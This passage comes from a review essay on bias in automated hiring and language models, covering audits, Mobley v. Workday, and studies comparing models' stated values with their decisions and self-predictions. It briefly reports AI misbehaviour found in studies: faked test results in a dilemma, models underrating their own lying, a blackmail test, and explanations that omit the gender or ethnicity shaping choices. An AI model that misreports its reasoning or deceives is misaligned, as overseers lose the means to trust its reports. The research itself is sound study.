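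At this agency, an analyst turns an employer's requirements into search terms, enters them into a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do or which candidates the search leaves out. An audit that gave the platform matched profiles to score would miss anyone who never appeared in the results.

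Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which gives a selection-rate ratio of about 0.93. Some of the shortlisting figures were much less equal:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

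People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. In either case, even a perfect comparison of the other candidates would give no information about them.

The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The share of candidates shortlisted fell by about half over the same period, which would have roughly halved the gap even if the ratio between men's and women's shortlisting rates had stayed the same. But that would have left a gap of more than 3 points, so the ratio must also have moved closer to one.

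The data contain no information on skills or experience, so they can't show whether equally qualified men and women had different chances. Galdón-Clavell also can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates. A matched-pair test could isolate the platform's effect, but only if the vendor or the agency allowed it.

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) conclude from such cases that as software takes over more of the hiring process, evaluators need evidence about more of it. A good result on single applications doesn't show that a search finds the right people, and good results on both don't show who eventually gets hired.

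### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary and give candidates ten business days' notice, according to *Pramana* (2026). The audit compares selection rates or scores between groups, so an employer can comply without testing any matched pairs. The required comparisons cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

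Galdón-Clavell describes a study by Wright and colleagues of 391 employers, only 5 per cent of which had posted an audit. Of the published audits, 96 per cent reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with poor results may have kept them private or decided that the law didn't cover their tools, so the published audits don't show that most hiring tools would pass. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller found weak enforcement in December 2025.

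The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, a date set by changes agreed in May 2026, their providers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after release. Monitoring could reveal changes like those in Barcelona, which a single audit would miss, but much of the necessary data belongs to employers rather than the companies that build the software.

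Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI, according to Mills.

### The Workday case

A lawsuit can give outsiders evidence that companies would not publish. The most important current case is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections, some within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*). Karvonen and Marks used the same college as a racial cue, but they didn't test Workday's software, so their results can't show how it handled Mobley's applications.

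The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue under the theory of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Selection rates are therefore more directly relevant to such claims than matched pairs. The US government has told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, but the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that this doesn't affect private lawsuits.

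In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed. The next month she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the federal age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

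Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers make the decisions and choose whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contain no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

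Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications end that way with or without them. Comparing each employer's selection rates by age before and after it switched a feature on would be more informative. Graduation dates might roughly substitute for the missing ages. Running matched applications through the same software would then show whether the software responds to a cue for age, or whether any difference comes from the applicants' other qualifications or from the employers.

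## Do models treat matched cases as they say they would?

Pager and Quillian could compare survey answers with callbacks because they had both for the same employers. Researchers have rarely collected both kinds of data for the same language model. Most either audit a model's decisions or ask about its values, and those who do both usually compare its general statements with its choices in invented dilemmas.

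### Three numbers

To measure the gap between what a model says and how it treats applicants, a researcher needs three numbers in the same unit. Let *s* be the effect the model says a name should have on callbacks, *f* the effect it predicts names would have on its own decisions, and *r* the effect an audit measures. Then

*r* − *s* = departure from the principle the model professes

*r* − *f* = error in the model's prediction about itself.

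Suppose a model's stated principle is that race should make no difference to who gets an interview (*s* = 0), and its prediction is that it would call back equal numbers of White and Black applicants with identical résumés (*f* = 0). An audit then finds that it calls back White names 2 percentage points more often than Black names, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 2.3. The result differs from both *s* and *f* by 2 points, and the interval excludes zero, so the model's behaviour departs from its stated principle and its prediction is wrong. Gao and colleagues found a callback gap of about this size and precision for GPT-3.5-turbo, but they did not ask the model for *s* or *f*.

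This test also needs a large sample. With 500 pairs instead of 24,024, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, and the researcher could not tell whether the model's treatment of the pairs matched its stated values.

The two gaps can also differ, as these invented models show. Positive numbers favour White applicants.

| Model | *s* | *f* | *r* | *r* − *s* | *r* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
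| Professes and predicts equal treatment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicts its own bias correctly | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicts a bias it doesn't have | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Says employers should favour Black applicants | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model in the last row treats everyone equally and would pass an ordinary audit, yet it doesn't do what it says it should.

A model may also give a different prediction each time. If repeated answers leave a standard error of 0.5 points around *f*, and the audit has one of 0.15, the standard error of *r* − *f* is

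√(0.5² + 0.15²) = 0.52,

and the interval around the 2-point gap widens to between 1 and 3 points. Asking the question once and treating the answer as exact would hide this.

Testing one trait in one model can show only the size of the gap between stated and actual treatment of matched cases. As with the Milwaukee employers, finding out whether statements predict treatment requires many observations, across several traits or models, for example, in which both vary.

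### General values and specific choices

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models about 56 values, such as loyalty and social power. Each question concerned one of 11 topics in one of 12 countries, such as religion in the United States. In the statement prompts, the model said how strongly it agreed with the value, or how much it resembled a person who held it. In the choice task, it picked between two short descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it.

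The main measure was an F1 score. If *b* is the number of cases in which a model rejects the value in both tasks, and *m* is the number in which its two answers conflict, then

F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*).

The score ignores cases in which the model accepts the value both times, so it is lower for models that seldom reject anything. If two models each contradict themselves in 15 of 100 cases, one that rejects the value both times in 20 cases scores 0.73, while one that does so in 5 cases scores 0.40.

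GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 0.18 and GPT-4o-mini 0.56, but their shares of conflicting answers were much closer, at 19 and 15 per cent. Across all seven models, the shares ranged from 14 to 19 per cent. If a model accepted values three-quarters of the time in both tasks and its answers in one were unrelated to its answers in the other, 37.5 per cent would conflict. The observed shares were well below that, so statements probably did help to predict choices for most of these models. GPT-3.5-turbo may be an exception, because in nearly all its conflicts it rejected a value and then chose the behaviour that expressed it.

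Some conflicts may come from the test materials. A language model wrote the descriptions of behaviour, and people from the relevant cultures rated 88 per cent of the 90 they checked as correct. In one apparent conflict, a model endorsed loyalty and then chose to criticise fellow members of a religious group in public, but a loyal member might well do that.

Gu and colleagues used the method from the first section, with 23 general questions and several specific cases for each. They asked every general question in ten wordings. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings and follows it in 60 per cent of the specific cases, the deviation is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about equality and fairness, it was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

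Chance could produce a good part of this deviation. A model that answered ten general and ten specific prompts at random would show an average deviation of about 0.18. Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows quickly when a model stops giving an answer it had given consistently. Some of the divergence figures look unreliable. For one question, Gemini has a deviation of 0.31 and a divergence of zero, which is impossible under the formula.

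A change of answer isn't always a contradiction either. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then declined to steer a car into two people to save five. The two answers can both hold because the general question was about sacrificing only one life.

When GPT-4.1 played Peter, it chose the better-looking partner, but when it played Kate, with the same looks and salary, it chose the one who earned more. This result is more telling and doesn't depend on the general question. The two cases are close to a matched pair, although the partners' genders changed too.

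### Ranking sixteen values

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared whole rankings of 16 values. For the stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer 1,200 questions, such as "Which is more important to uphold" followed by two values. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but exposing the deception would halt promising trials for dying patients.

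Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the values behind each possible action. A value then gained or lost points as chess players do, winning when the model chose an action it supported. The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

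The coefficient was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Each model ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing, and that 13-place difference alone subtracts 6 × 13² / (16 × 255) = 0.25 from the coefficient. With only 16 values, chance is an unlikely explanation only for coefficients beyond about ±0.5. So the results don't show that the models choose the opposite of what they say, but they are evidence against a strong positive relationship.

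Chiu and colleagues also found that the models' choices were more consistent than their statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's choices scored 0.76 across five kinds of setting, and its statements scored 0.55 across five wordings. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. The comparison somewhat favors choices, because each ranking inferred from them combines many dilemmas, which reduces the effect of odd answers.

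The five wordings also mix *s* with *f*. One is about which value "should take precedence", which is a question of principle (*s*), and another is about which value the model favours "in practice", which calls for a prediction of its own conduct (*f*). A model could answer the two differently without being inconsistent, and averaging the answers makes it impossible to tell which kind of statement failed to match the model's conduct.

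### When a model may answer "depends"

Mahajan and colleagues gave the same values and dilemmas to 24 models and changed only the permitted answers. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, as in the study by Chiu and colleagues, the coefficient was about 0.2. The coefficient rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions.

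The likely reason is that a forced choice makes a model rank values even when it has no preference between them. A model may clearly put privacy above creativity but have no settled view on respect versus truthfulness. If it has to choose between respect and truthfulness, its answer is close to random, but that answer counts as much as its firm preference for privacy. Letting the model opt out removes many of these near-random answers.

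When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the coefficients for many models fell to around zero or below. Some models hardly ever chose an action, which left little to rank. The main result therefore depends on which part of the comparison allows neutral answers.

But the method behind the 0.7 discards every neutral answer, and these made up between 48 and 100 per cent of answers to the general questions. If a model mostly answers "depends", there is little for its choices to contradict. Gu and colleagues had to drop Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of their general questions. Discrimination is easier to test this way than a ranking of abstract values, because a model's answer that race should never affect hiring gives a definite *s*.

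Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by showing each model its stated ranking before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and Claude models' choices moved further from theirs. So reminding a model of its principles may not be enough to make it apply them, at least with 16 principles at once.

### Is a dilemma an audit or a survey?

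In Milwaukee, the description of Chad was part of the telephone survey, not the audit. Describing an imaginary AI system to a model and asking what it would do is much more like that survey than like a tester's visit. On this view, the studies by Chiu, Shen and Gu compare general statements with specific ones, and a gap between them isn't yet a gap between what models say and what they do.

The line between saying and doing is less sharp for models than for employers. An employer talks to an interviewer and then has to call an applicant, whereas a model produces text both times. The two kinds of test still differ in whether the prompt gives the model a task to perform or a story to imagine itself in. The task experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a model has to carry out what it picks, are at the task end of this range, and the faked medical trials are at the story end.

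The evidence is mixed on whether models' choices in dilemmas predict anything else. Chiu and colleagues found that the values models favoured in the study's dilemmas were associated with their behaviour on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got weaker results when they tried to predict models' behaviour in one set of scenarios from their behaviour in another. They had a language model write new cases from descriptions of nine existing tests, ran other models on the new cases, and compared the results with those from the original tests. The average correlation was only 0.14, both overall and for demographic gaps in decisions such as loans and parole, though it reached 0.56 for a test of extreme conduct such as blackmail. Sampling noise lowers all these figures, but a gap in one set of invented cases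 is still a poor guide to the gap in another, so researchers who want to know how a model screens résumés should probably test it on résumés.

### Praise for the group, penalties for the dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found a striking contrast between what models say about a group and how they judge speakers of its dialect. The study adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play people recordings in two dialects and ask what the speakers are like. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, as well as unmatched tweets in both. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They also asked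 the models directly about African Americans.

When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them with only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". When the prompt contained only text in African American English, the models' strongest associations were all negative. Their associations with the dialect were less favourable than any recorded in surveys of American stereotypes going back to 1933.

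The researchers also had models make decisions about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

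Hofmann and colleagues didn't ask the models whether dialect should affect a verdict. If they had, and the models had said it should not, *r* − *s* would be 6.6 points for convictions and 4.9 for death sentences. Their direct questions were about the character of African Americans, so the answers gave neither a principle about verdicts nor a prediction of them. Ten of the twelve model versions were forms of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which predate modern chatbots. The models also had to decide guilt from one tweet, which no court does, so the trials have the same weakness as other invented dilemmas. The researchers describe the details of their tasks as constructed.

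Part of this pattern may come from a general bias against non-standard writing, but tests with Appalachian English and garbled text couldn't account for the whole effect. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that post-training is a cause. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models linked to African Americans when the group was named improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those linked to the dialect hardly moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. People who rate a model's answers can easily spot an insult to a named group, but they are less likely to notice a less favorable judgment of someone who writes "they be feelin".

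*Aligning to What?* (2025) applied the same technique to another set of models, and all of them gave unfavourable descriptions of African Americans even when the prompt named the group. Because these models showed prejudice whether or not the group was named, their explicit descriptions did not give a false impression of fairness.

### Does dialect still matter to newer models?

Later studies suggest that it does. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label short introductions and messages with identical content in both dialects. The study collected 144,402 answers and found that the models reproduced racial stereotypes. The audit of different racial cues by Tonneau and colleagues, described earlier, also found that dialect changed GPT-5.2's advice in a way that names did not.

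*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model saw both versions of a tweet at once than when it saw them separately. The opposite happens with names, where models rate applications equally if they see them side by side and only the name differs. A model may recognise four résumés with different names as a fairness test but treat two dialects as a real difference in quality. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

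The problem could plausibly persist for two reasons. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, often give higher scores to text in standard English. If they do, post-training could teach a model to avoid racist statements while also biasing it against the dialect.

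But some of the newer tests may exaggerate the effect. The annotation study used dialect texts written from a list of known features. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which extends the method to housing and Nigerian varieties of English, used a language model to write the Nigerian versions. Hofmann and colleagues found that text with more dialect features triggers stronger stereotypes. If the test texts use those features more often than real people do, the tests would show larger gaps than real applicants face.

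### Unbiased answers, biased associations

Bai and colleagues looked for the same mismatch with a test borrowed from psychology. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the preprint of an article that appeared in 2025, they gave models a list of words and had them attach one of two group labels or names to each. A typical list mixes pleasant and unpleasant words. If *p* is the share of words given to one group that fit its stereotype, and *q* is the same share for the other group, then

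bias = *p* + *q* − 1.

A model that assigns words at random scores about 0. A model scores 0.6 if 80 per cent of the words it assigns to White names are pleasant and 80 per cent of those it assigns to Black names are unpleasant.

Bai and colleagues found that models that passed direct tests of prejudice still showed stereotyped associations. They then had the models make decisions about people from the same groups. The association scores predicted these decisions better than did an older measure based on how a model represents words internally. But to calculate that relationship, they put both tasks into one prompt, so the words a model had just linked with a name were still in its context when it made the decision. This could make the link between association and decision look stronger than it would be in separate conversations.

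Decisions matched the associations more closely when a model had to divide roles between two people (relative decisions) than when it judged one person (absolute decisions). This makes the result harder to apply to hiring, because many screening systems assess one applicant at a time.

It is also unclear what a word association test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the long argument over the human version, whose scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. Some psychologists think the test mainly measures which words occur together in a language. A model trained to predict text would be likely to learn those patterns however it treated job applications. Under the formal measure, a word score is not *r*, because no applicant gets better or worse treatment.

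The associations also appeared in somewhat later models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, from 2026, repeated the word test on medical topics and found an average score of 0.38 overall and 0.61 for race. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22, perhaps because a weak model pairs words more haphazardly. The paper on inference-time reasoning found that letting models reason before they answer reduces some of these biases but not others. All of this work predates the models released in the second half of 2026, so it is not known whether the strongest current models would show the same biases.

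### Can a model predict its own gaps?

Blandfort and Pawar come closest to measuring *r* − *f* in another part of their study. They used the 70 yes-or-no decisions written by Tamkin and colleagues to measure how much more or less often a model answered yes for each group than for a 40-year-old white man. They then asked the model to predict those gaps. Seven of their 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had gaps stable enough to predict.

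They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should be more accurate than its answers about AI in general.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's measured gaps |
|---|---|
| Model on itself, given a description of the decisions | −0.11 |
| Model on AI in general, given the same description | +0.15 |
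| Model on itself, given the exact questions | +0.26 |
| Model on AI in general, given the exact questions | +0.26 |
| Average measured gap in the other models | +0.31 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general, and looking at other models instead worked at least as well. The −0.11 is uncertain because it comes from only 33 gaps per model in a few kinds of decision, and a separate analysis of the smaller models gave +0.35. But in that analysis, the models' predictions agreed with one another (+0.74) much more than with their own behaviour. Each model's description of itself seems to come from a general picture of AI behaviour that the models share.

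On average, the predictions were only about 2 percentage points below the measured gaps, but this average overstates their accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The result resembles that for the employers in an earlier section, whose statements are right on average but predict nothing.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested harmful conduct, such as giving in to pressure to lie. Models estimated their own rates of such conduct at about 15 points lower than the rates they gave for AI in general. They showed no such flattering bias for demographic gaps, perhaps because a gap in either direction could look bad.

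Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described what the model used to do.

A model can also explain a decision after making it. Such explanations differ from both *s* and *f*, and are no more reliable. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models mentioned a physician's gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03 per cent of their reasons, although each accounted for 3 per cent or more of the weight in their choices. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word associations after someone asked whether it might be wrong. The biased answers were already in the conversation, so ChatGPT did not have to predict them.

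### The missing study

No published study appears to have asked a model for its hiring policy and then audited the same model with matched applications. Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions rather than principles, and résumé auditors have mostly assumed that models would profess equal treatment. That assumption is probably right, but a model might also say that employers should give some preference to under-represented groups. In that case, the small gaps in favour of Black applicants that Gao and colleagues found in many models would be partly consistent with what the models profess.

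For the newest models, *r* may be too small for the comparison to show much. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect of demographic cues on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to applicants. For GPT-6 Luna, its measure of how often applicants fall out of the top five ranged from 24.5 to 50 per cent when the researchers changed demographic details, but was 29.6 per cent when they changed nothing. If a model like this said that it ignores race and treats identical applications identically, it might be right about the first and wrong about the second.

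A researcher could run the missing study by asking for *s* and *f* in separate conversations, about the same job and decision that the audit uses, and letting the model answer "it depends". Asking other models about *f* too would show whether the answer contained any self-knowledge. Age would be useful to include alongside race and gender, because Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models less willing to call back older applicants. A model that predicts no gap for any trait may therefore be most wrong about age.

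If *r* then differed from *s*, the researcher would still want to know whether the model had tried to set the trait aside and failed. One way to find out is Christian and Mazor's method of letting a model consult a copy of itself that has not been given the person's race or gender, so it doesn't have to predict what it would have decided without that information. Access to the blinded copy led to fairer decisions. If a model receives the copy's answer and still gives a different one, the difference can't be due to a failure to predict that answer.
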